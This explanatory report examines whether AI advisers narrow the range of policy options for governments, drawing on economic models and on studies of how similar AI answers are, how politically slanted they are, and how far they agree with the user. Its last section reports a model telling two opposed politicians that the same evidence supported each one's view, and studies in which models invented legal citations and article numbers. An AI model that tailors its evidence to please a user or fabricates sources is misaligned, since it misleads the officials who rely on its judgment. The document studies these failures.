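Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of error in the rankings. They always hold in the error model behind the table, where a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, a fresh list gives no advantage, so sharing the algorithm causes no loss. With a third kind of error and 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples mostly show small losses, about 4% in one case and far less in another with three firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there.

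The model fits most policy advice poorly because two governments can adopt the same housing policy, while two firms can't hire the same person. The model is more relevant when governments compete for the same car factory, or when one minister has several places to fill. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee with two vacancies that can either hire the top two people on its list or hire only the first, then meet again the next day, make a new list and hire the best person left. Under their first condition, it should meet again. By the same reasoning, a minister who can fund two pilot projects might take one from a chatbot's list and the other from a list that officials wrote without seeing the chatbot's.

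### Why opponents can inform a leader better than a neutral expert

Multiple advocacy, in which opposed advisers each argue their case, has a theoretical defense as well as a historical one. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, based the theoretical defense on how hard advisers work. In their model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a leader can adopt policy A, adopt policy B, or change nothing. There may be good evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither, and looking for it takes effort. If advisers find evidence for both policies or for neither, the leader does best to change nothing. She can't prove how hard an adviser looked, so she can only reward him according to what she decides.

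Suppose a search on one side takes an adviser one unit of effort and finds evidence 40% of the time. The leader hires one neutral adviser and rewards him for any change of policy. If he searches on one side only, he earns the reward 40% of the time. Searching on both sides raises this to just 48%, because evidence for both policies cancels out and nothing changes. The reward must therefore be at least 12.5 units (1/0.08) to justify the second search, and the leader pays six units on average for two units of work. Rewarding him when nothing changes would be worse, since he could earn that reward without searching at all.

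The leader could instead hire two advocates and reward each only when his policy wins. Each wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so a reward of about 4.2 units is enough to motivate him. She pays two units on average, which is exactly what the work costs. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, likewise finds that partisan advisers cost less to motivate than impartial ones.

Advocacy has drawbacks when evidence arrives gradually. An advocate who hears that his opponent has found evidence can at best draw, so he stops looking unless the leader also pays him for a draw. Beniers and colleagues show that the leader can save money by having the advocates take turns, much as spending ministries ask for money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. But taking turns takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

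This argument is weaker for AI advisers, because a chatbot can draft the case for both sides in a minute and nobody pays it by results. It still applies to the aide who uses the chatbot, because he has little reason to ask for the opposing case once he has one his minister likes.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, give a different reason for hearing opponents. In their model, the experts already know all the facts but want different decisions from the leader. A general who wants a bigger army than the minister does will tend to exaggerate threats. The minister knows this and discounts what he says, so she learns less even from his true warnings. Consulting a second general who also wants a bigger army never helps her, but consulting someone who wants a smaller army than she does always helps, and if the two experts can answer each other, she may learn the whole truth.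 Since both experts know the same facts, the gain comes entirely from their opposed interests.

If chatbots behaved like these experts, two that lean the same way politically would be little better than one. But the experts in the model choose their words to steer the leader, whereas a chatbot may lean one way because of its training. A leader who knew the size and direction of that lean could correct for it without a second adviser.

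Adding a friendly adviser can make another adviser less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) compares an ally, who shares the leader's politics and whose information overlaps with hers, with a more biased opponent who has independent information. An adviser tells the truth only if his bias is small enough, and the limit is stricter when the leader already knows more, because an exaggeration then moves her decision less and is less likely to push it further than he wants. In this model, the leader should therefore hire the better-informed opponent if he will be truthful, and add the ally only if the opponent would remain truthful. A chatbot that agrees with its user is much like the ally.

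### Why less communication sometimes helps

The models so far treat the advisers' knowledge as fixed, but governments also learn by trying policies and watching each other. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups that learn this way. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains his model with doctors who choose between two drugs. The old drug works for 50% of patients and the new one for 50.1%, but the doctors don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she prefers, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to.

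Among 1,000 patients, the new drug cures one more on average than the old one, while chance typically shifts the total by about 16 up or down. An unlucky round can easily convince a doctor that the new drug is worse. If every doctor sees every result, they may all give it up together, and nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor sees only two neighbors' results, a few are more likely to keep using the new drug until its advantage shows. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups were slower but settled on the better drug more often.

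Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with other numbers. For groups of six, the advantage of sparse connections fell to about 2% when the new drug worked for 51% of patients, and vanished at 53%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups and when each doctor treated more patients per round. On easy problems, less communication only made learning slower. They conclude that cutting communication is poor general advice, although a group does benefit from holding different opinions for a while. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that measures which keep opinions diverse can do harm if they stop scientists from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Zollman is now similarly cautious, and argues in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) that there is no single answer to whether more connections are good or bad.

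Policy reforms are fairly hard to learn from. Few governments try any given reform, the results take years, and the effects are often small beside everything else that happens to an economy. If an early trial goes badly by chance and a chatbot gives every finance ministry the same discouraging summary, they may all drop a good policy. The danger comes more from constant communication than from communication itself. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who communicated only occasionally could do better than people who communicated continuously, because they explored on their own in between.

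Copying can also hide evidence. In one of Zollman's examples, people each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but she has already heard three people say "red", so she sensibly says "red" too. Nobody after her learns about her blue marbles. Likewise, if governments copied each other despite private doubts, a model trained on their announcements could miss those doubts.

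What people share also affects whether they come to agree. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston or take up oxygen. Half of the simulated scientists saw evidence that clearly favored oxygen, and half did not. When the two halves exchanged only what each theory predicted, they went on favoring different theories. When they also exchanged how strongly they favored each theory, both halves came to favor oxygen. This suggests that a chatbot would spread a consensus faster by reporting which theory economists prefer than by reporting what each theory predicts. That would be useful if the economists were right, as the scientists who favored oxygen were.

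### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a group of the most able ones. Their solvers were short computer programs searching for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each solver had three different numbers from 1 to 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. It took each number in turn, checked the value that many places ahead, and moved there if the value was higher. It stopped when none of its numbers led to an improvement. Ten solvers chosen at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better working together than the ten with the best individual scores. Hong and Page argued that the best solvers are alike and that this outweighs their greater ability. They also published a theorem meant to show why.

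In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that some other solver can then always improve on its result, and that several copies of a solver do no better than one. She illustrated the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the highest value. The best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws will be fifty copies of the single best one, which sometimes gets stuck, so the "diverse" group wins because it contains that solver and all the others.

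Thompson reproduced the simulation. But when she made groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random group. She therefore attributes the simulation's result to randomness. Romaniega (2023) extends the criticism to politics and rejects the philosopher Hélène Landemore's use of the theorem to defend democracy.

Thompson's objections are convincing, but one of them is weaker for AI than for people. She says it is artificial to assume that several copies of a solver do no better than one, because ten people told to paint a house won't all paint the same wall. Fifty ministries that consult the same chatbot are much closer to copies, although its answers still vary by chance. Even the trivial version of the theorem is useful here, because adding a different adviser can help when adding another copy can't.

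The simulation also assumes that every solver wants the same thing and can tell which of two solutions has the higher value. Politicians who disagree about rent control often disagree about what would count as an improvement. Passing a proposal from a socialist to a libertarian may produce two rival proposals, which gives the leader more choice but brings neither politician closer to a best answer.

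### What the models leave open

All of these calculations need numbers that nobody has for political advice. Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same errors on questions with known answers, and studies cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found more overlap among more capable models. Choosing models with different origins may not reduce this overlap much, since *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that a shared lineage did not predict shared errors. But models that make the same errors on these questions won't necessarily overlook the same policies.

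The correlation among the human advisers that AI might replace is even less certain. Examples such as the IMF's similarly trained staff and British economists in the 1970s, who were overwhelmingly Keynesian, suggest that it can be high.

The accuracy an AI adviser needs to make up for lost variety depends heavily on how correlated the human advisers were. Suppose one AI replaces the five economists who estimated the cost of the housing program. If their errors were independent, the AI's typical error has to be 55% smaller than one economist's to match their average. If their errors correlated at 0.6, it only has to be 18% smaller. To match five independent advisers who each had a 30% chance of raising the best policy, the AI has to raise it 83% of the time. If the five acted as a single adviser 60% of the time and independently otherwise, the AI only has to raise it 51% of the time.

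The leader could also keep the five human advisers and add the AI. If the AI also has an independent 30% chance of raising the best policy, the chance that at least one of the six raises it is 88%. But if the humans only suggest policies from the AI's list, the chance falls to 30%.

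## Tests of how varied AI arguments are

The formulas for shared advice depend on how much AI advisers overlap. Several research groups have tried to measure this by giving many models the same open question and comparing the answers. None used a leader's own questions. The closest tests used newspaper debates and proposed American regulations, while the best-known test used everyday requests such as writing a slogan.

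### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed to a chatbot. They sent 100 of these requests 50 times to each of 25 models, which produced 125,000 answers. They used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, settings that give the models considerable freedom in choosing words.

To compare two answers, they turned each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, as Peter and colleagues did with key phrases. The similarity of lists a and b is:

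(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in list a. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0.

Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 71% and 82%, depending on the pair. The average was 81% for DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to advertise a phone case, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Answers from the same model were even more similar. On average across models, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 80% for 79% of requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly compared it to a river.

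Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they score fairly high on similarity even if their ideas differ. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the words or ideas are the same. Jiang and colleagues compare these scores only with those for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 10% and 20%. They acknowledge in the current version of their paper that this is not a matched baseline.

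Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a more demanding comparison using many of the same answers. They looked for pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find them, they had a language model label the idea in each answer and, separately, grouped the answers' lists of numbers. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. Two answers with different ideas would therefore score at about the lower end of the 71% to 82% range.

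Some of the effect remains in this test. Pairs of answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors directly. A river appeared in 90% of the original answers they examined and in 80.5% of 750 new ones from 15 mostly newer models. The rest used many different rare ideas, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Weaving appeared in only about 3% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, although an earlier version of *Artificial Hivemind* had described the answers as "just two primary clusters", rivers and weavers. The current version more cautiously describes two visually prominent regions in a plot.

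An adviser with one dominant idea and many rare ones is more hopeful than an adviser with only two ideas. An aide who asks once will probably get the river metaphor, but one who asks repeatedly or differently can find the alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

Neither group knows how varied people's answers would have been. Many people might well compare time to a river too, as writers have since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

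Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording the request in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, would make the answers more varied. The new prompts changed the wording of the answers more reliably than they added ideas. The answers became more spread out by most measures, and under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be sorted fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the share of answers too unclear to sort roughly doubled.

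### A comparison with 500 people

Legal judgments offer a better human baseline. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models. The questions included how many weeks someone should have to wait for a criminal trial and how many days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. The models and about half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the other people gave their ideal amount.

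The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less. On some questions of judgment, the models answered as if there were only one fixed answer. Patel and colleagues had removed the most extreme answers from both groups. This probably made the people look more alike than they were, so it is unlikely to have caused the difference. They also found that the models' answers tended to favor the government and corporations more than people's answers did.

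The models were prompted to answer each question with only a number and no reasoning, so the test couldn't measure the reasons and alternatives a minister wants. But the models' answers did vary less than those of people who answered the same questions, even though those people weren't chosen for their disagreements.

### Essays for newspaper debates

The New York Times used to run a feature called Room for Debate, in which several invited writers answered one question in short essays. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 essays from 195 of these debates and had five models write on the same questions. They added 61 forums from the Boston Review, where the essays are longer. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. These are much newer than the models in *Artificial Hivemind*, although OpenAI, Anthropic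 and Google have since released stronger ones.

In the simplest test, each model received only the question. For each Times debate it wrote as many essays as there were human writers, and Kim and colleagues picked one typical main argument to represent it. Another AI model extracted the arguments and judged which ones overlapped. Two of the researchers checked by hand whether the overlap was substantial in 100 pairs, and each agreed with the AI judge on 93% of them.

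Their main measure is the share of arguments that are unique within a group. Suppose five writers discuss rents. Two want a cap, one wants more building, one wants a tax on empty homes, and one wants the government to do nothing. Three of the five arguments have no match, so 60% are unique. If five models all recommend a moderate cap with exemptions for new buildings, none of their arguments is unique.

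Debates with more writers need an adjustment, because a bigger group has more chances of a match. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the average result across random samples of up to five writers. If two writers in a debate of nine agree, then when either one is sampled, there is a 50% chance that the other is not, so each of their arguments counts as half unique.

| Share of arguments that were unique | Human writers | Models given only the question |
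|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six recent Boston Review forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |
| Supporting arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

For example, in a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers agreed. Others wrote about how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, about religious purification, and about the need to make people wash their hands. The models' argument was sensible, and across all the debates 77% of their main arguments matched something a human writer had said, but the models nearly all chose the same argument.

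The rows on supporting arguments compare essays that reach the same conclusion. Human writers more often relied on a specific case, such as the failure to prepare for Hurricane Sandy, or on a concrete step, such as separating bicycle lanes from cars. Models more often wrote that "research indicates" something or appealed to a general principle. This would matter to a minister, whose officials can look up what happened in the hurricane but would struggle to check research that isn't named.

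The models might have repeated each other because they had learned from the original debates. The six recent forums partly test this, because the Boston Review published at least some of them after three of the five models had finished training. The gap was smaller in these forums but still large.

The 3.4% figure understates the range of arguments a user could get from the models, for two reasons. It reduces each model's output to one typical argument, so it measures only the overlap between models. It also falls quickly when arguments come in pairs. If two models propose a rent cap, two propose building and one proposes a tax, only 20% of the arguments are unique, but the reader still has three options.

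### Did the editors inflate the human figure?

Editors of a debate page presumably look for writers who will disagree, and they can steer a writer away from an argument that someone else is already making. The models had no editor and didn't know what the others were writing. The 65.3% is therefore closer to what people produce with a good editor than to what they produce on their own.

Five officials from the same department would probably repeat each other far more, as the IMF's similarly trained economists seem to have done. A minister whose aides already agree with each other might lose little by replacing them with five chatbots. A leader who practices multiple advocacy has someone doing the editor's job, and would lose much more by asking five models one plain question instead.

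Patel and colleagues' participants had no editor and still gave more varied answers than the models did, so editors can't account for the whole gap.

### Asking for variety and pooling the answers

Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays, as many as there had been human writers, with claims and supporting arguments as different as possible. The share of main arguments that were unique within a model's set ranged from 45% for GPT-5.5 to 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this measure, the instructions worked well, and Gemini's essays differed from each other more than the human ones did.

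But these essays also often differed from the human ones. A typical model produced only 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made. In the Times debates, between 40% and 52% of the models' arguments matched none of the human ones. In the cleanliness debate, for example, one model argued that sterile habits keep people from connecting with each other. Kim and colleagues didn't judge the quality of the arguments, so some of these additions may be useful and others padding.

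Pooling all five models, each from a different company, raised the share of human arguments recovered to 73.9%. If each model independently had a 50% chance of recovering an argument, five models would recover about 97% of the arguments (1 − 0.5^5) and two would recover 75%. By this rough calculation, the five models recovered about as many arguments as two independent models would. Part of the shortfall from 97% may come from arguments that are hard for anyone to think of, rather than from blind spots that only models share.

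The pooled figure looks better when compared with what the human writers produced. The pool recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several writers in a debate had made. It also recovered 67.8% of the arguments that only one writer had made, which the other writers in that debate had all missed or left out. A second panel of human writers might have missed many of those arguments too, but the study didn't include one. The pool also had more essays, about 27 per debate compared with about five by people.

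An aide who asks five models for variety would therefore probably get most of what a panel of outside writers would say, along with many points that none of those writers would make. Someone then has to read it all and decide which proposals deserve a serious case. A minister who asks one model a plain question gets very little of this variety.

### Comments on American regulations

Proposed regulations are closer to a government's daily work than newspaper debates are. US federal agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before they finish it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathered 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026. In a sample of comments about provisions that agencies later changed or added, the agencies had copied a commenter's wording in 11% of cases for changed provisions and 26% for new ones. The comments are therefore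 a record of arguments that sometimes affect the law.

Spangher and colleagues built a test called DOCKETBench from 558 rulemaking proceedings in which people had made 43,371 distinct claims. They showed five models the provisions of each draft rule and asked what comments the public was likely to submit. Another model compared each AI claim with the most similar human claims. In the basic test, only 18% to 30% of a model's claims made the same point as a human claim.

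Most of the other AI claims were on a subject that people had raised but made a point that nobody had made. Such a claim isn't necessarily wrong or useless. The 18% match rate is also hard to judge because the results don't include how often one human commenter's claims match those of the others. The kinds of claims are easier to compare, and the table shows them for GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

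| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argue about procedure, such as unclear wording | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

People who dislike a rule are more likely to write in about it, so the 30.4% probably overstates public opposition, much as editors' choices make a debate page more varied. The difference still matters for the range of options, because dropping a proposal is one of them. GPT-5 mini wrote about 47 claims per proceeding, of which, on average, about 40 were requests for changes and two or three were objections to the proposal. A minister who used it to review a draft bill this way would get a long list of amendments and could easily miss the few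 objections to having the bill at all.

GPT-5 mini also wrote roughly the same number of claims whether people had made three claims about a draft or more than 12,000. Its claims covered nearly every provision, while people concentrated on a few. A reader would learn little from its list about which parts of the draft would be controversial.

### Which groups the models agreed with

Spangher and colleagues also calculated how often an AI claim and a human claim were on the same side when both addressed the same point.

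| Model | Government bodies | Industry | Labor unions | All commenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 59% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 60% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 47% | 44% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 46% | 53% |

Four of the five models agreed most with government bodies that had filed comments, while the fifth, GPT-5, agreed slightly more with industry. Four of the five agreed least with unions, while Llama 3.1 agreed least with expert organizations. Other researchers directly test whether models lean left or right, which is a separate question.

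Human commenters also tend to disagree with unions, which weakens the union result as evidence of bias. Spangher and colleagues compared people's claims from different proceedings at the same agency and found that these claims agreed with union claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23% to 36% of the time. They conclude that the models side with the median commenter, who doesn't share the unions' demands on safety. Three quarters of union claims concern safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. For GPT-5, the gap between unions and everyone else could also be due to chance.

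An adviser that sides with the median commenter could still serve a leader badly. She can usually guess what the typical commenter thinks, but she needs the union's comment because the union may know about a danger that others have overlooked.

The Llama models and GPT-4o mini date from 2024 and the two GPT-5 models from 2025, so a minister in late 2026 would probably use something considerably stronger. Agreement with unions rose from 38% to 61% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, but the share of claims that matched a human one fell slightly, from 20.5% to 18.1%. The exact percentages probably don't apply to current models, but nothing here suggests that greater ability alone brings a model's arguments closer to people's. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, most of them newer, also repeated themselves about as much as the ones in *Artificial Hivemind*.

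### Personas and missing information

An obvious response is persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person or group. Spangher and colleagues had each model write separately as an industry body, a union, an advocacy group, an expert organization, a government agency, a law firm and an ordinary citizen. They then pooled the results.

The pooled answers covered 12 to 27 percentage points more of the human claims. Most of this gain came from the models writing more, since four of the five wrote three to six times as many claims as before. The share of a model's claims that matched a human one rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. Writing as a union also didn't make a model much more likely to reproduce claims that unions had made.

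Personas did change which side a model took. GPT-5 agreed with union claims 76% of the time when it wrote as a government agency and 51% when it wrote as a citizen. A minister who asks a chatbot to argue like a trade union may therefore get a different position, but not the reasons the union would give.

A more detailed persona gave a similar result for the newspaper essays. Kim and colleagues described an actual writer to the model, including the writer's background, tone and main argument, and asked for an essay from that writer's perspective. When they changed the writer but kept the same model, 18.4% of the model's supporting arguments were unique, still less than half the human rate.

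Giving the model more facts was somewhat more effective. Spangher and colleagues collected studies, statutes and other evidence from comments on unrelated proceedings, and supplied the most relevant items with each request. GPT-5's match rate rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. This suggests that the models lacked information more than instructions, although the personas were only short descriptions, and more detailed ones might do better.

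Asking an AI model for evidence without supplying any can backfire. In a side experiment, an instruction to cite the law raised the share of AI claims that cited a statute from 1.0% to 85.8%, compared with 15.9% for humans. Spangher and colleagues think many of the AI citations were probably invented.

### Why the answers converge

Among possible causes of repetition within one model, post-training has the most direct evidence behind it. The review by Peter and colleagues had already pointed to it, and newer tests isolate its effect better. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares models before and after post-training by having them write a story that begins "Once upon a time". Both versions of each model share the same design and original training text, so those factors can't explain a difference between them. The stories were substantially less varied after post-training,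 and the larger post-trained models generally wrote the least varied ones.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) goes into more detail using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. Across 13 versions and 15 tasks, the same post-training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. This is fairly encouraging, because it means a company might preserve more variety by choosing different training examples without giving up post-training. The loss was in the trained model itself and did not come from writing out its reasoning before answering.

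In post-training, companies often use a reward model, a program that scores answers according to what people seem to prefer. Kim and colleagues gave pairs of essays to two reward models and four other automatic evaluators. All six tended to favor essays with common arguments over those with unique ones. For essays by people, they did so in 59% to 75% of the debates. Training a model on these scores would therefore tend to reward common arguments. Kim and colleagues didn't train a model this way to see whether it would use them more often, and some arguments are presumably common because they are good.

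Averaging people's tastes may add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and found that reward models matched the human ratings less well when the raters disagreed. A model that applies a single standard of quality will do badly with an answer that half of the raters love and half dislike, and many political proposals divide people in this way.

Post-training is a better explanation for why one model repeats itself than for why rival companies' models agree. To explain the agreement, Patel and colleagues point to the companies' overlapping collections of web pages and similar designs and training methods. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. They couldn't test this because the companies keep their training data secret. Some of the agreement may also arise because certain ideas are popular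 among people, as with the river.

Spangher and colleagues suggest that so many of the model's claims in the regulatory comments may also concern procedure because the legal language of a draft rule leads it to write like lawyers and agency staff. They didn't test this, but it would be easy to describe the same rule in ordinary words and ask again. If they are right, officials could get more varied objections to a policy by explaining it plainly to the model instead of pasting in the draft law.

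## Tests of political lean and of agreement with the user

A model can offer a minister a varied list of proposals and still give a slanted judgment on which one is best. Political lean, a steady tendency of a model's answers to favour one side, would push every leader who asks in the same direction. A sycophantic model would instead agree with each leader, so a socialist and a conservative would stay as far apart as before, or move further apart.

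An invented example shows how answers to different leaders separate the two. The scores run from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

| Model's answer when the user is | A left-wing leader | Nobody in particular | A right-wing leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning model | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Mirroring model | −6 | 0 | +6 |
| Model that does both | −7 | −3 | +1 |

The middle column measures political lean, and the gap between the outer columns measures how much a model mirrors the user. The mirroring model would score as perfectly neutral on a test that doesn't mention the user.

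### Questionnaires and conversations

The best-known tests are political questionnaires, which fill in only the middle column. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, an online quiz about economic and social questions. Lucau and Voicu cite a 2025 study in which every leading model scored left of center on 2,500 political statements. But few ministers will ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a slogan. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* also reports that academic audits have found that the answers depend more on the prompt than on the model.

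In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times had chatbots discuss politics with simulated users. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the 61 topics came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and that half of the simulated users had no stated politics while the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Grok steered conversations towards the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the center-left. On average, all four moved users on both extremes towards the middle and towards the views of experts, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics.

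A chatbot with a political lean can moderate users on both sides. If a chatbot sits left of center at −2 and moves each user a fifth of the way towards itself, a user at +8 ends at +6 and a user at −8 ends at −6.8. The gap between them shrinks from 16 points to 12.8.

UnHerd (2026) called the Financial Times analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. One limit is that the users were simulated, so the test shows where the chatbots steered a conversation but not whether a politician would have followed.

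If the result holds, chatbots would reduce extremism but also narrow the range of options. The article, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, compares chatbots with radio and television, which gave elites and experts a monopoly. In early 1970s Britain, an adviser that followed expert opinion would have steered ministers towards Keynesian policies and away from both monetarism and many worse ideas since forgotten.

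A model can also lean toward different advice for different countries. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested eight models, all now old. Every one recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to China. If China and one of these Western countries had consulted the same model in a crisis, the Western leader would probably have received the more aggressive advice. Overall, Gemini 1.5 and two other models tended to recommend escalation, while versions of Claude and GPT tended to recommend reducing the conflict, so a president who asked two models might at least have learned that the answer was open to dispute.

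### Why five models chose the Communists

*Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), describes an experiment run in the last week before Japan's election of February 8, 2026. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and Sho Miyazaki invented 36,300 voters who differed in gender, region and their positions on 12 issues, such as defense spending, nuclear power and the consumption tax. They asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party each voter should support. The advice depended on current information, and all five models could search the web.

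In Hall and Miyazaki's tests, a voter's policy positions changed a party's share of the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender and region changed it by 0.5 to 7, which is roughly what a voter would want. When the positions were left-leaning, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house. Several other parties took similar positions, so a model that only matched positions would have spread its recommendations among them. When the researchers gave no positions, three of the five models often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, and four rarely recommended the Communists.

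Hall and Miyazaki trace the result to what the models could read. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, *Akahata*, on an open website, while Japan's major news organizations block AI companies' programs from reading their sites. The party's pages were among the sources the models cited most. In his newsletter, Free Systems, Hall adds that he and Miyazaki had the models label 30 web addresses as news or public relations. The models labeled every major newspaper and television network correctly but often labeled the Communist site as news.

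Citations don't prove the cause, since a model may cite a page in support of a choice it would have made anyway. Still, the explanation fits the results better than a general left-wing lean does, because such a lean wouldn't account for the choice of one left-wing party over the others. The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hall repeated the basic experiment in March with the latest ones and wrote that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would probably all recommend the Communists to a left-leaning voter.

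The models followed each voter's politics but then narrowed the choice of parties within one side. A test for political lean or sycophancy could easily miss this. A left-wing minister who asked for proposals could receive one party's program, presented as independent reporting, without its rivals' versions. Free Systems expects parties to start writing deliberately for AI systems. That would end the Communists' advantage, but the party with the best web team might then gain a similar one.

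### Invented reasons for real bills

Lucau and Voicu argue that legislators should worry less about a stable political lean than about a model's ignorance of their country. Their evidence is the Romanian test in which models invented reasons for some bills. They ran each model five times on every bill, for 450 answers in total. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, scored 4.45 out of 5 for covering the official arguments but only 4.09 for factual accuracy. It found the right kinds of argument but supported them with made-up article numbers and wrong dates. Within the Llama family, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored hardly better than one with 8 billion.

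But none of the study's measures recorded whether an answer favored the left or the right. An AI judge scored coverage, accuracy and closeness to the official text, and the automatic measures compared things like wording, meaning and legal references. The task also left little room for a political lean, because each model had to guess the official reasons for a bill that already existed. So although the study is good evidence that invention is a serious problem, it provides hardly any evidence that political lean is a minor problem.

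When an AI adviser invents facts, it also affects the range of options. A proposal based on a law that doesn't exist appears well supported, and may displace a proposal with real support.

### Two politicians and one body of evidence

AlgorithmWatch tested sycophancy with a request that a German policy analyst might write. The model had to draft replies to two politicians' offices that wanted help with testimony on AI regulation, and judge which position had better support. Both offices had asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties, but the model replied to the office of Saskia Esken, of the center-left SPD, that the evidence favored strong regulation, and to the office of Friedrich Merz, of the center-right CDU, that it favored caution about sweeping regulation. It gave both answers with "medium confidence".

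But the two emails differed in more than the name. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's office wrote that it worried about compliance costs. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The reversal could have come from the stated opinions, the party labels or that instruction. AlgorithmWatch describes these as small tests and reports that similar changes made no difference in other cases. Sometimes the chatbot pointed out that the request assumed a particular answer.

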